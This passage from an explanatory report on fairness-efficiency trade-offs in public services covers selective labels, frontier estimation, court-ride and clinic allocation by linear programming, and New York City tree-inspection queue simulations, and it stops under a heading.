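Many agencies have records only for the people they chose to help. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether a defendant commits an offence while awaiting trial only if it grants bail. This is called the selective labels problem. It is especially awkward for a frontier, because drawing one means comparing the existing policy with policies that would have chosen different people.

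Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, offer two approaches to working out what we can still learn from such records. They study rules for making decisions about people, and their frontier plots each group's error rate and a measure of unfairness, so lower numbers are better.

The first assumes that people with known outcomes are typical of people with the same recorded characteristics whose outcomes are unknown. If a bank lends to one in four applicants of a certain kind, each borrower can then stand for four applicants. The assumption fails if a loan officer turned people away because of bad interviews that were not recorded. The bank must also have lent to some applicants of every kind.

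The second approach needs no assumption about how people were selected. Liu and colleagues suppose that the existing rule was right about everyone whose outcome is missing, which is the case most favorable to that rule. If another rule still does better for both groups without being less fair, the existing rule is not on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes were.

Suppose a bank knows the outcomes for 400 of 1,000 applicants in each group. Its current rule misjudged 100 of those 400, and a proposed replacement would have misjudged 60. The two rules disagree on 20 of the other 600 applicants. Even if the replacement misjudges all 20, it makes 20 fewer errors in each group than the current rule.

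This approach covers only yes-or-no outcomes and measures fairness by comparing how often each group gets a favourable decision. It also requires every kind of applicant to include some people known to have succeeded and some known to have failed. In their draft of October 2026, Liu and colleagues were still developing the statistical test for this approach, though they already had one for the first. If no replacement passes, the existing rule might be on the frontier, or it might fall short in a way the records can't reveal, so an agency could not use that result to prove that a gap between groups is unavoidable.

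### Uncertainty along the whole curve

Even with complete records, a frontier estimated from a sample tends to look too good. Suppose GetCalFresh tries ten advertisements that would each bring in 30 applications a week on average. By chance, the most successful one will probably bring in about 38. A frontier drawn through the best results would show 38, but the same advertisement would probably bring in about 30 the following week. A common remedy is to choose the best policy using one part of the data and measure its results using another.

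Econometricians showed in 2024 how to put intervals around a whole frontier. Their method describes the frontier with a support function, which gives the best score available for every possible set of weights people might give the groups. Suppose an English application counts as 1 and a Spanish one counts as *w*. The all-English budget then scores 36 + 3*w* and the all-Spanish budget scores 7 + 13*w*, and the support function takes the higher of the two. The two budgets tie when *w* is 2.9, which is the same as the exchange rate.

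Each best score is an average over people, so it has a sampling error that statisticians can estimate. They can also work out how the errors at different weights are related, which lets them test claims about the whole curve. For example, they can test whether a policy is farther from the frontier than chance would likely explain, or whether removing group membership from a rule's inputs makes the results worse. Researchers who applied the method to algorithms that choose hospital patients for extra care found alternatives that were both more accurate and fairer.

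Liu and colleagues connect the first test to American employment law. An employer whose hiring procedure screens out more of one group must show that the procedure is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the procedure is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. A statistical test that allows for sampling error makes it harder for either side to win an argument about alternatives because of a lucky sample.

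Sampling error can also favour one group over the other. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) find that when a single prediction model serves two groups, estimating it from limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. A planner who aims for one point on the frontier may therefore end up near another, which weights the groups differently than the planner intended. The likely distance between the two points shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people from both groups.

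Fallah and colleagues also work out how to divide a sample between the groups. If the planner knows how characteristics such as income are distributed in each group, it should sample more heavily from the group that matters more to its goal and whose characteristics vary more. If it doesn't know this, and the same characteristics predict outcomes very differently in the two groups, it should sample similar numbers from each. Sampling in proportion to population can be a poor choice in either case.

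### Whether equity needs a larger trial

An agency might worry that pursuing equity as well as good results would require a much larger experiment. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculated how many people a randomised trial needs in order to find a policy close to the best one. In the simplest case, where the trial has to learn about each kind of person separately, a sufficient number grows in proportion to

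σ²*km* / ε²

leaving out constants and slowly growing terms. Here *k* is the number of kinds of people, *m* is the number of options for each, σ² measures how much results vary by chance, and ε is how far below the best policy the agency is willing to fall. Halving ε takes four times as many people.

A simpler model of how people respond can reduce the number sharply. If a weighted sum of *d* characteristics predicts the results, *d*² replaces *km*. With 1,000 kinds of client and two options, *km* is 2,000, while with 20 characteristics, *d*² is 400. The reduction is real only if the model is roughly right for every group.

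These bounds on sample size are the same whether or not the agency also wants to spend similar amounts on each group. The agency needs the trial to learn how people respond to help. It can calculate how much a policy spends on each group without a trial, provided it knows the costs and the make-up of the population. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues caution that the bounds give a sufficient number of people, and that more exact bounds might still show that equity requires a somewhat larger sample.

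The reasoning also works only if the agency directly controls its measure of equity, as it does with equal spending and demographic parity in who gets a ride. Equal gains and equal final outcomes depend on how people respond, so the agency has to estimate them from the same trial. The San Diego target also depends on how people respond. GetCalFresh can decide how much to spend on Spanish advertisements, but it has to use the small Spanish campaign to estimate what share of the resulting applications will come from Spanish speakers.

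## Computing the frontier by optimisation

Once an agency has estimated what each group gains from spending, it can calculate which allocations lie on the frontier. The court rides in Santa Clara County are a good example because Chohlas-Wood and colleagues set out the whole calculation, from ranking clients to plotting the curve.

### Ranking clients by effect per dollar

The researchers had records of 22,283 cases from the public defender's office between 2017 and 2019. They used the 2017 and 2018 cases to build a model that predicts a client's chance of coming to court without help, using facts such as age, race, past attendance and distance from the courthouse. They applied it to clients with hearings in 2019 and priced rides at 5 dollars a mile. They assumed that everyone who gets a ride attends, so the effect of a ride is the client's chance of missing court without one.

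To get the most appearances for the money, the office ranks clients by

*ρ* = [*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] / *c*

where *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the client's estimated chances of attending with and without a ride, and *c* is what the ride costs. It then works down the list until the money runs out. Suppose one client lives 2 miles away and has a 10 per cent chance of missing court, while another lives 8 miles away and has a 30 per cent chance. The first ride costs 10 dollars and scores 0.01, and the second costs 40 dollars and scores 0.0075. The nearer client gets the first ride, although the other is three times as likely to miss the hearing.

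Every extra mile moves a client down the list, so the $80,000 budget comes to $7.40 per white client but $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Longer rides also cost more, so the gap in the number of rides is probably wider than the gap in spending.

### A penalty for unequal spending

An office that dislikes this gap can build its dislike into the calculation. For two groups, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues would score a policy by its utility

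*U* = *A* − *λ*₁|*S*₁ − *S*| − *λ*₂|*S*₂ − *S*|

where *A* is the share of clients who appear in court, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the average amounts spent per client in each group, and *S* is the average over all clients. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, whichever way it runs. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the office minds a gap. If *λ*₁ is 0.004, spending a dollar less than average on each client in group 1 is as bad as losing 4 appearances per 1,000 clients. The researchers tried this value in simulations with an average budget of 5 dollars a client. One of their methods, which learns the best policy while the programme runs, spent 3.36 dollars below the average on each Vietnamese client without the penalty and 2.21 dollars below it with the penalty.

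The office then looks for the policy with the highest utility that keeps average spending within the budget, *S* ≤ *b*. If it can write this as a linear program, a computer will find the answer quickly. In a linear program, both the score and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the chances *v*ₓ that a client of kind *x* gets a ride, so *v*ₓ = 0.5 means a coin toss for each client of that kind. Average spending and the number of appearances are weighted sums of these chances, but the absolute values are not, because their graph has a corner at zero.

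A standard trick gets round the corner by adding one new unknown for each group, *w*₁ and *w*₂. The program is then:

- Maximise Σ *p*ₓΔₓ*v*ₓ − *λ*₁*w*₁ − *λ*₂*w*₂
- with 0 ≤ *v*ₓ ≤ 1 for every kind of client,
- Σ *p*ₓ*c*ₓ*v*ₓ ≤ *b*,
- −*w*₁ ≤ *S*₁ − *S* ≤ *w*₁ and −*w*₂ ≤ *S*₂ − *S* ≤ *w*₂.

Here *p*ₓ is the share of clients of kind *x*, Δₓ is the effect of a ride on them and *c*ₓ is its cost. The score leaves out people who would appear anyway, since no policy changes their number. Suppose a policy spends 2 dollars less than average on each client in group 1. The last line then requires *w*₁ to be at least 2. A larger *w*₁ would only lower the score, so the best solution has *w*₁ exactly equal to 2, the absolute value the office wanted.

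Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could solve such a program with 1,000 kinds of client, 10 groups and 5 forms of help in one or two seconds on an ordinary computer. Squaring the gaps would produce a harder type of problem. If the office could use any utility, the problem would be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

So there is a practical reason to use absolute values, but the choice is also a moral one. The tenth dollar of a gap counts as much as the first, whereas squaring would penalise small gaps very little. The penalty is also the same for spending too much on Vietnamese clients as for spending too little. Raising *λ* can therefore bring spending up to parity but never past it, although some people in the researchers' survey wanted the costlier group to get more than its proportional share. An office that agrees with them would have to write a different target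 for each group into the program.

### A cut-off for each group

The researchers drew their frontier for the invented population with two groups of equal size and enough rides for a third of the clients. All rides cost the same, but a ride raises attendance less in one group, called the target group. A ride no longer guarantees attendance here. Each client has a characteristic *x*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and attends with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Without a ride, *z* is *x* − 1 in both groups. With one, *z* is 2*x* − 1 in the target group and 3*x* − 1 in the other.

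Every point on this frontier comes from a pair of cut-offs, one for each group. A client gets a ride if the effect per dollar is above the cut-off for their group, and clients exactly at the cut-off may have to draw lots. This is because any policy can be replaced by one that spends the same amount on each group but spends it on the members with the highest effect per dollar. The gap in spending, and therefore the penalty, stays the same, and at least as many people come to court.

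For 3,000 clients and 1,000 rides, the formulas give these results:

| Allocation | Rides to target group | Rides to other group | Cut-offs (target, other) | Extra appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | 156 | 844 | 21.4 and 21.4 points | 304 |
| Best for *λ* = 0.01 | 335 | 665 | 19.0 and 27.1 points | 297 |
| Equal false negative rates | 483 | 517 | 16.8 and 31.0 points | 280 |
| Equal numbers, chosen by cut-off | 500 | 500 | 16.5 and 31.4 points | 278 |
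| Equal numbers, chosen at random | 500 | 500 | None | 172 |

(The cut-offs are in percentage points of extra chance of attending. For this example the penalty is twice as large as in the formula for *U*, because the researchers count gaps both in who gets a ride and in who doesn't.)

The cut-offs let us state the moral question in terms of particular people. With equal numbers, the office gives a ride to a client in the target group whose chance of attending rises by 17 percentage points, and turns away someone in the other group whose chance would have risen by 31. Dividing the other group's cut-off by the target group's gives the exchange rate, which is 1 at the point with the most appearances and 1.9 at equal numbers. Appearances also fall faster as more rides move to the target group. Moving the first 179 rides reduces the total by 7, and moving the next 165 reduces it by 19.

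Random allocation, which falls below the frontier, produces 132 fewer appearances than the best policy. Giving both groups the same number of rides accounts for only 26 of those, and choosing at random within each group accounts for the other 106.

The false negative rate here is, among people who would attend only if they had a ride, the share who don't get one. In the researchers' figure, the policy that equalises this rate between groups lies on the frontier, close to equal numbers. It would suit an office with a *λ* of about 0.018, but the office they imagine has a *λ* of 0.01 and would think the policy gives up too many appearances. An allocation can have equal rates without being on the frontier. Random allocation does, since two-thirds of the people who need a ride miss out in each group.

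Cut-offs work when there is one kind of help and each client belongs to one group. With more kinds of help, even ranking by effect per dollar can fail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give an example with an average budget of 1 dollar per person and two options, one costing 10 dollars and the other 1. For a tenth of the people, the costly option raises the chance of success from 10 to 60 per cent and the cheap one raises it to 30. For everyone else, the costly option raises it from 10 to 20 per cent and the cheap one to 12. The cheap option does more per dollar for both kinds of people, so ranking gives it to everybody, which produces 138 successes per 1,000 people. A linear program finds that spending the whole budget on the costly option for the responsive tenth produces 150.

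Cut-offs that differ by race or ethnicity also face a legal obstacle, because they would probably have to pass strict scrutiny in the United States. The researchers suggest that policymakers could use geography or income instead, but then the cut-offs would no longer match the groups whose outcomes the frontier compares.

### Weights and floors

Outside the court-ride model, there are two common ways to trace a frontier. An agency can give each group a weight, maximise the weighted sum of their outcomes, and repeat this with different weights. Or it can use the *ε*-constraint method, which means setting a minimum for one group's outcome, maximising the other's, and repeating this with different minimums.

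Suppose the clinic with 1,000 dollars counts each town patient as 1 and each village patient as *w*. If *w* is below 2.5, the best plan is to treat 100 people in town and nobody in the village. If *w* is above 2.5, the best plan is to treat 40 people in the village and nobody in town. At exactly 2.5, every point on the frontier ties. Trying a hundred weights would therefore probably give only the two ends of the line. The same pattern holds for the California advertising frontier, where the tie is at 2.9. A floor works better on a straight frontier. For example, requiring 20 village patients gives 50 in town and 20 in the village.

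Weights work better on a frontier that bends outwards, such as the court-ride frontier. Each weight gives one point on it, and a weight of 1.9 on appearances in the target group produces equal numbers of rides.

Real data often give a less smooth frontier. *Fair Policy Targeting* uses weights to find efficient rules for admitting students to an entrepreneurship programme, then picks the fairest. It has data on 335 applicants, about a quarter of them women, and allows at most 150 places. With one set of applicant characteristics, a weight of 0.27 on women's outcomes led to an estimated 37.6 per cent of women and 27.2 per cent of men going on to work in a start-up. Raising the weight to 0.38 changed neither figure, but at 0.85 the rates were 43.2 per cent for women and 22.4 per cent for men.

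A floor can produce a point that isn't on the frontier when several allocations tie for the maximum. Suppose only 30 people in town are sick, and the clinic requires at least 20 village patients. It can treat everyone in town for 300 dollars, which leaves enough for 28 people in the village. But a program that only maximises town patients might stop at 30 in town and 20 in the village, since treating more villagers doesn't raise the number in town. This point is weakly Pareto optimal, because no alternative is better for both groups, although one is better for the village and no worse for the town. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) gives a test for such points, which holds each group in turn at its current outcome and maximises the other's. If neither can improve, the point is on the frontier.

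### Allocations that no weight selects

There is a more serious problem with weights, and it appears if the clinic has a start-up cost. Suppose it must pay 400 dollars for a vehicle before it can treat anyone in the village. Consider three plans:

| Plan | Town | Village | Score with weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All town | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Shared | 30 | 12 | 30 + 12*w* |
| All village | 0 | 24 | 24*w* |

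No plan dominates another. The shared plan scores at least as high as the all-town plan only if *w* is 5.83 or more, and at least as high as the all-village plan only if *w* is 2.5 or less. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the shared plan never has the highest score. The same is true of every other way of sharing the money.

A frontier point is usually called supported if some set of weights selects it and unsupported if none does (*ParetoChat*, 2026). When the choices are all-or-nothing, the number of unsupported points may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, according to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025).

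If the clinic's managers see only the plans found using weights, they will think they must abandon either the town or the village. The list would leave out the shared plan, which someone who cares most about leaving neither place without treatment would want. Setting a floor of 12 village patients produces that plan and leaves 300 dollars for the town, enough to treat 30 people there.

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another remedy, the weighted Tchebyshev method. The method takes the best result each group could get on its own, here 100 in town and 24 in the village, and chooses the plan whose largest weighted shortfall from those results is smallest. If shortfalls are measured as a proportion of the best result, the shared plan falls short by 70 per cent in town and 50 per cent in the village. Each of the other two plans falls short by 100 per cent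 for one group, so with equal weights the method chooses the shared plan.

The clinic could also choose at random between the extreme plans. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proves that, in its model, randomised policies extend the frontier only where the frontier without randomisation is non-convex.

### When weights are enough

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Fair Policy Targeting* claims that the frontier consists of exactly the policies that maximise a weighted sum of the two groups' welfare for some weight between 0 and 1. Half of this claim holds without convexity. If both weights are positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum is on the frontier, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum.

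The other half, that every frontier point is selected by some choice of weights, needs convexity. Suppose we start with all the pairs of outcomes that some policy can reach, and add every pair that is worse for at least one group and better for neither. If this enlarged set is convex, then for any frontier point there is a straight line with the whole set on one side and every pair that would dominate the point on the other, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

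*Fair Policy Targeting* argues that the enlarged set is convex because each group's welfare is linear in the policy, so that halving everyone's chance of a place halves the gain. Welfare is linear, but the proof also requires that a mixture of two permitted policies be permitted. The admissions example uses yes-or-no rules that admit anyone whose score passes a threshold. Mixing two of them equally would give some applicants a 50 per cent chance of a place, which no yes-or-no rule can do. The lemma therefore doesn't guarantee that weights find every efficient rule in that application. Viviano and Bradic found more efficient allocations when they let the rules use probabilities. Bian and colleagues warn more generally that weighted sums can miss efficient policies when the permitted policies don't form a convex set, and they regard this as typical of many kinds of policy.

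*Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) cites evidence that the same condition fails in the design of structures that should be both light and stiff. It can also fail in simple problems. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations*, Li, Motoki and Zhang (2024) model two users who buy energy together at a price that depends on how much they buy in total. The feasible set was convex when the first unit of energy was worth about 3 to one user and 6 to the other, but not when it was worth about 40 and 4.

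Varying the weight between two objectives is guaranteed to find the whole frontier when the set of possible results is convex, but it can also do so when the set isn't convex. In *Representation in District-Based Elections*, Aybas, Celebi and Dutt (2026) study how to allocate seats between two parties when the winner in each district should suit local voters and the whole delegation should match the statewide vote. Seats can't be divided, so the possible results are separate points. Even so, varying the weight finds the whole frontier in their linear model.

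To see why, suppose a party has too few seats statewide and lost three districts with 45, 40 and 30 per cent of the vote. Giving it the first seat raises the share of that district's voters with a representative they voted against from 45 to 55 per cent, an increase of 10 percentage points. The increase is 20 percentage points for the second seat and 40 for the third, while each seat brings the delegation one seat closer to the statewide vote. Because the increase per seat grows at every step, the frontier bends outwards and each point on it has a weight that selects it.

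Court rides follow the same pattern, because each extra ride for the target group goes to someone it helps a little less. The clinic with the vehicle does not, because treating its first village patient means treating 42.5 fewer town patients, and treating each later one means treating 2.5 fewer. An agency whose exchange rate falls like this as it helps more of the costlier group should use floors instead of weights.

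## Tracing a frontier by simulation: tree inspections in New York City

The court-ride calculation is possible because a ride has a known cost and a predicted effect, neither of which depends on who else gets one. But in many public services, people wait in a queue, and each person's wait depends on who else is in it. New York City's parks department gets tens of thousands of requests a year about problems with street trees, such as hanging branches or roots that lift the pavement, and a forester has to inspect the tree before a crew works on it. The city publishes a target time for each type of request, called a service-level agreement. The target is 8 days for illegal tree damage and 14 days for hazards, although inspectors generally reach the hazards sooner.

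Liu and Garg asked which targets the department could meet, and how much service the city would lose overall by treating its five boroughs more equally. The figures below come from the 2026 version of their study.

### Two levers and a queue

The department can change each borough's budget, meaning its share of the inspections, and the priority that each type of request gets within a borough.

Liu and Garg start with a simplified model in which requests arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Waiting times then depend on spare capacity, which is the number of inspections a borough can do in a day minus the number of requests it has to inspect. With one type of request, the department can promise that nine in ten will wait no longer than

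*z* = 2.3 / spare capacity

days. (The 2.3 is −ln 0.1, because one request in ten may miss the target.) A borough with one spare inspection a day can promise 2.3 days, and a borough with two can promise 1.15. The third brings the wait down to 0.77, so each extra inspection helps less than the one before.

The efficiency loss is the sum of waits for all requests in the city, with more important types weighted more heavily. The equity loss is the sum, across request types, of the gap in weighted wait per request between the worst-served and best-served boroughs. Lower is better for both. Because the axes show a citywide total and a measure of inequality, a policy can improve on both while one borough gets worse service.

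### What makes equity expensive

Suppose a busy borough gets 16 requests a day and a quiet one gets 4, all equally important, and the city can do 26 inspections a day. The city then has 6 spare inspections a day to divide between the two boroughs.

| Spare inspections (busy, quiet) | Promised wait in days (busy, quiet) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0.58 and 1.15 | 13.8 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.77 and 0.77 | 15.3 |

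The first row is the most efficient split, which in this model divides spare capacity in proportion to the square root of the product of the number of requests and their weight. People in the busy borough wait half as long, because a spare inspection there shortens the wait for 16 requests a day instead of 4. The second row is the most equal split. Its total cost is higher by about 1.5, or 11 per cent, and this difference is the price of equity.

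For any number of boroughs and types of request, Liu and Garg prove that the relative price of equity is

(*W* / *G*) × Σ (*qᵢ* − *eᵢ*)² / *eᵢ*

Here *G* is the total cost under the most efficient policy, and *W* is the part of that cost that comes from waiting rather than from requests that nobody inspects. For each combination *i* of borough and type, *qᵢ* and *eᵢ* are its shares of spare capacity under the most efficient and most equitable policies, respectively. In the example every request is inspected, so *W* / *G* is 1. The shares are 2/3 and 1/3 under the efficient split and 1/2 each under the equal one, so the sum is 1/9, or 11 per cent.

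The price of equity is large only when the boroughs differ and the city has little spare capacity. If each borough got 10 requests a day, the efficient split would already be equal, so the price would be zero. With 12 spare inspections instead of 6, every wait in the table would halve. Both totals would then halve too, which would halve the absolute price but leave the relative price at 11 per cent. Extra capacity lowers the relative price only if some requests go uninspected, and Liu and Garg prove this for the case where those requests weigh equally on every borough.

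### Replaying 2019

The department can't use its own numbers in this formula because it has no spare capacity. The 2019 data contain 75,076 requests but only 48,340 completed inspections, and in the simplified model such a queue grows without limit. If the calculation leaves out uninspected requests, the best policy is to inspect nothing, because there are then no delays to count. Requests also arrive at an uneven rate, and can rise tenfold after a storm, as they did in August 2020.

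Liu and Garg therefore wrote a simulator that replays the requests of 2019 day by day under any policy they give it:

1. The day's real requests join the queue in their borough.
2. The simulator takes the number of inspections the city really did that day and divides them among the boroughs according to their budgets.
3. Each borough divides its inspections among the types of request according to their priorities, and mostly takes the oldest requests first.
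4. At regular reviews, every 26 days in Manhattan and every 80 in Brooklyn, the borough drops some of the requests still waiting. The policy sets the chance of this for each type.

At the end, the cost per request for one type in one borough is

*r* × [*πz* + 100(1 − *π*)]

where *r* is the weight of that type, *π* is the share of requests inspected and *z* is the median wait of those inspected, in days. A request that nobody inspects therefore counts the same as a wait of 100 days. In Manhattan in 2019, inspectors looked at half the reports of illegal tree damage, with a median wait of 4 days. The weight is 8, so the cost is 8 × (2 + 50) = 416. Nearly all of this comes from the penalty, which means that the losses mainly measure whether an inspector came at all and only secondarily how soon.

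The weights are 10 for hazards, 8 for illegal damage and tree removals, 6 for "other", and 4 for pruning and for problems with roots, sewers and pavements. Liu and Garg chose them after talking to the department, because the inspectors' risk ratings differed too little between types to match what staff considered urgent.

A policy in this simulator has 5 budget shares, 30 priorities and 30 chances of dropping a request, so there are too many combinations to try them all. Liu and Garg used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the policies simulated so far, uses it to propose 64 promising new ones, simulates those and repeats. They tried 3,200 policies looking for the lowest efficiency loss, another 3,200 looking for the lowest equity loss, and 2,304 looking for good policies in between. The last search used a method from *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy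 Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2021). This method favours policies that seem likely to push the whole frontier outwards, so it can find points that no set of weights would select.

### Past practice was inside the frontier

The table gives the losses under three policies for 2019, averaged over 25 simulations and divided by the losses from what the department actually did.

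| Policy | Efficiency loss | Equity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 1 | 1 |
| Most efficient | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Balanced | 0.808 | 0.447 |
| Most equitable | 0.902 | 0.426 |

All three policies do better than past practice on both measures, so by these measures the department could have narrowed the gaps between boroughs without losing any efficiency. Moving from the most efficient policy to the most equitable one raises the efficiency loss by 12.8 per cent and cuts the equity loss by 48 per cent. The balanced policy achieves nearly all of that cut while raising the efficiency loss by 1 per cent, far less than a straight line between the two extreme policies would give.

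Budgets seem to matter less here than priorities. The balanced policy moves only about 3.4 per cent of inspections from one borough to another, but it inspects between 95 and 99 per cent of hazards in every borough, compared with between 70 and 86 per cent under the department's policy. It does this by dropping less important requests. In the Bronx, for example, the share of pruning requests that get an inspection falls from 85 per cent to 10, so the new policy does not dominate the old one for residents waiting for a tree to be pruned.

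The gains are also measured by comparing real inspections with simulated ones. Traffic never delays simulated inspectors, and they inspect nearly every report of illegal tree damage almost at once. Liu and Garg adjusted the simulator to match past delays, but some of the improvement could still come from inspections running more smoothly in the simulator than in the city. Simulating the department's actual 2019 budgets and priorities would help show how much.

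### A closer look at the most equitable policy

The shares inspected and the median waits that Liu and Garg publish make it possible to work out roughly where the remaining inequality is. Each number below is the gap in cost between the worst-served and best-served boroughs, and adding up a column gives the equity loss. (The totals reproduce the published ratios to within about 0.01.)

| Type of request | Past practice | Most efficient | Balanced | Most equitable |
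|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 134 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Illegal tree damage | 272 | 174 | 0 | 24 |
| Other | 160 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pruning | 254 | 43 | 69 | 31 |
| Tree removal | 181 | 329 | 30 | 28 |
| Roots, sewers and pavements | 155 | 375 | 361 | 359 |

Three-quarters of the inequality left under the most equitable policy comes from requests about roots, sewers and pavements. Brooklyn and Manhattan get an inspection for nearly every one of these requests, while Queens gets one for 11 per cent. For this type of request, past practice was more equal than any of the three new policies.

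The most equitable policy also inspects 93 per cent of root, sewer and pavement requests in the Bronx, compared with 12 per cent under the balanced policy, and it makes a similar change in Brooklyn. These changes don't reduce the equity loss, because the measure only compares the best-served borough with the worst, and Manhattan and Queens are still far apart. In all five boroughs, the most equitable policy inspects fewer requests for tree removal than the balanced policy does.

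A search that minimises only equity loss does not penalise this kind of waste. The clinic had the same problem when it set a floor for the village, maximised town patients and left money unspent. If a longer search could find a policy that is just as equal but less wasteful, the true price of equity is below 12.8 per cent.

### The labels in 2021

Liu and Garg then ran the same three policies on the requests of 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2020 because of the storm. All three again did better than the department's real record on both measures, but their order changed. In 2021 the policy labelled "most equitable" had an efficiency loss of 0.686, lower than the 0.758 of the policy labelled "most efficient", so a manager who cared only about total outcomes and trusted the label would have chosen the wrong policy.

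The "most efficient" policy was the one with the lowest efficiency loss among thousands tried on requests from a single year, 2019, so some of its lead probably came from settings that happened to suit that year. More simulations of 2019 would not have revealed this, because they all use the same requests and differ only in their random draws.

The department also completed 16 per cent more inspections in 2021 than in 2019, and an incentive programme had encouraged residents to report more problems with roots, sewers and pavements. In the 2019 simulations, the "most efficient" policy left 71 per cent of such requests in Brooklyn uninspected, while the "most equitable" one inspected them all. This may explain part of the reversal, but nobody has tested whether it does.

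Daulton and colleagues note that when results are noisy, nobody can compute the true frontier, even for the policies already tried. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, adds that decision makers will then choose the wrong points, and that a fair test of a search method has to count those mistakes. An agency could reduce the risk of choosing wrongly by calling its policies A, B and C and showing the losses of each in several years. In New York, such a display would give good support to the claim that all three policies improve on past practice, since this held in every year tested, but much less support to any ranking of the three.

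### How much depends on the weights and the penalty

Department staff thought a hazard should count for much more than a pruning request. Liu and Garg rescored the same policies with other weights to see how much this mattered.

| Weights | Efficiency loss, most efficient policy | Efficiency loss, most equitable policy | Price of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As chosen (4 to 10) | 0.800 | 0.902 | 12.8% |
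| All types equal | 1.021 | 1.025 | 0.4% |
| Inspectors' average risk ratings | 0.964 | 1.015 | 5.3% |
| Chosen weights squared | 0.590 | 0.777 | 31.6% |

If all types count equally, none of the three policies is more efficient than past practice, although all are still more equal. So the finding that the department could have improved on both measures partly depends on accepting that some requests matter more than others. But when Liu and Garg tried 10,000 random sets of weights that kept the types in the same order of importance, the policies beat past practice on both measures in more than 99 per cent of them. They didn't search for new policies for each set, so there may also be policies that beat past practice with equal weights.

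The penalty of 100 days is another choice. When Liu and Garg doubled it to 200, they again found policies that improved on both measures, but the size of the trade-off changed. The policies also dropped even more of the low-weight requests, such as pruning, because the penalty for leaving a hazard uninspected had risen too. They suggest a penalty that grows faster as more of one type goes uninspected. The department's own remedy, which the simulation leaves out, is to set aside a few months with extra staff to clear old requests.

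Liu and Garg also simulated the three policies with 25 per cent more inspections. The trade-off between them became much smaller in absolute terms, as the simplified model predicts.

### Policies outside the search

The frontier covers only policies that give each borough a fixed share of the inspections. When Liu and Garg let the whole city share one pool of inspectors, the lowest efficiency loss fell by another 5.1 per cent. That is less than the price of equity, and they advised the department that dividing the budget well between boroughs would achieve most of what a single pool could. The frontier also leaves out policies that nobody simulated, such as sending an inspector to several nearby trees on one trip, so each point on it is only the best the search found by varying these two settings. When Liu and Garg wrote, the department was still redesigning its targets and had not used their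 results.

### Requests as a measure of need

The simulator counts time from when someone reports a problem, so a broken branch that nobody reports adds nothing to either loss. Residents of some boroughs report problems much later than residents of others.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, measured this delay without knowing when the branch broke, by using the fact that several people often report the same tree. If reports about a tree arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average time between them equals the average time between the break and the first report. So if later reports come every four days on average, the first probably took about four days too.

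They applied this to 223,416 residents' requests to the parks department between 2017 and 2020. Residents typically took 2.2 days to report a serious hazard in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. They took 111 days to report a problem with roots, sewers or pavements in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. The city dealt with the most dangerous cases within 2 days of the break in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens.

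In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They compared 9.6 million reports of all kinds in New York with about a million city inspections that no report had prompted. Among neighbourhoods where inspectors found the same conditions, those with higher incomes and more white residents sent in more reports.

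This weakens the equity measure in the tree study. If inspectors reached hazards in both boroughs one day after the report, the equity loss would show no gap, but the hazards would have been there for 3.2 days in Manhattan and 5.3 in Queens. The policy labelled most equitable would also cut Queens's share of inspections from 39.6 to 35.4 per cent. Liu and Garg say that the department could add the estimated reporting delays to each wait, which would correct the measured wait for trees that somebody eventually reports. The city would have to send inspectors out to find the others.

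## Drawing a straight line between two extreme allocations

Liu and Garg had to simulate thousands of policies to trace New York's frontier. For the food-assistance study, Koenecke and colleagues measured only the two ends, 36 English and 3 Spanish applications a day or 7 and 13, and filled in the rest by linear interpolation, which means taking weighted averages. If 80 per cent of the budget goes on English advertisements and 20 per cent on Spanish ones, the averages are

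- English: 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 7 = 30.2
- Spanish: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = 5.0

or about 30 and 5. On a graph with one axis for each group, all these averages lie on the chord, the straight line that joins the two end points. The researchers defend the method in a footnote, which calls it reasonable because the numbers of applications are neither very small nor very large.

Drawing the frontier as a straight line affects the moral argument, because anyone who gives each application a fixed weight will then nearly always want one of the two extreme budgets. If the true frontier bends outwards, the same people might prefer a mixed budget, and perhaps nearly the same one even if their weights differ.

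People commonly trust the chord for three reasons: costs may be constant, the agency may use each extreme policy part of the time, or returns may diminish, which would make the chord a cautious estimate.

### Constant costs

The straight line is exact if each result always costs the same, as in the first clinic example. Search advertising could behave this way over a middle range of spending, and the footnote may be referring to that range. Google's software looks for people similar to those who applied before, so it has little data to work with when a campaign brings in very few applications. A very large campaign runs out of people who are searching. Both problems are most likely near the ends of the line. At 20 per cent of the budget, the Spanish campaign would have 80 dollars a day and bring in about 4 applications. At 100 per cent, it would have far more money than the researchers tested.

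### Using each policy part of the time

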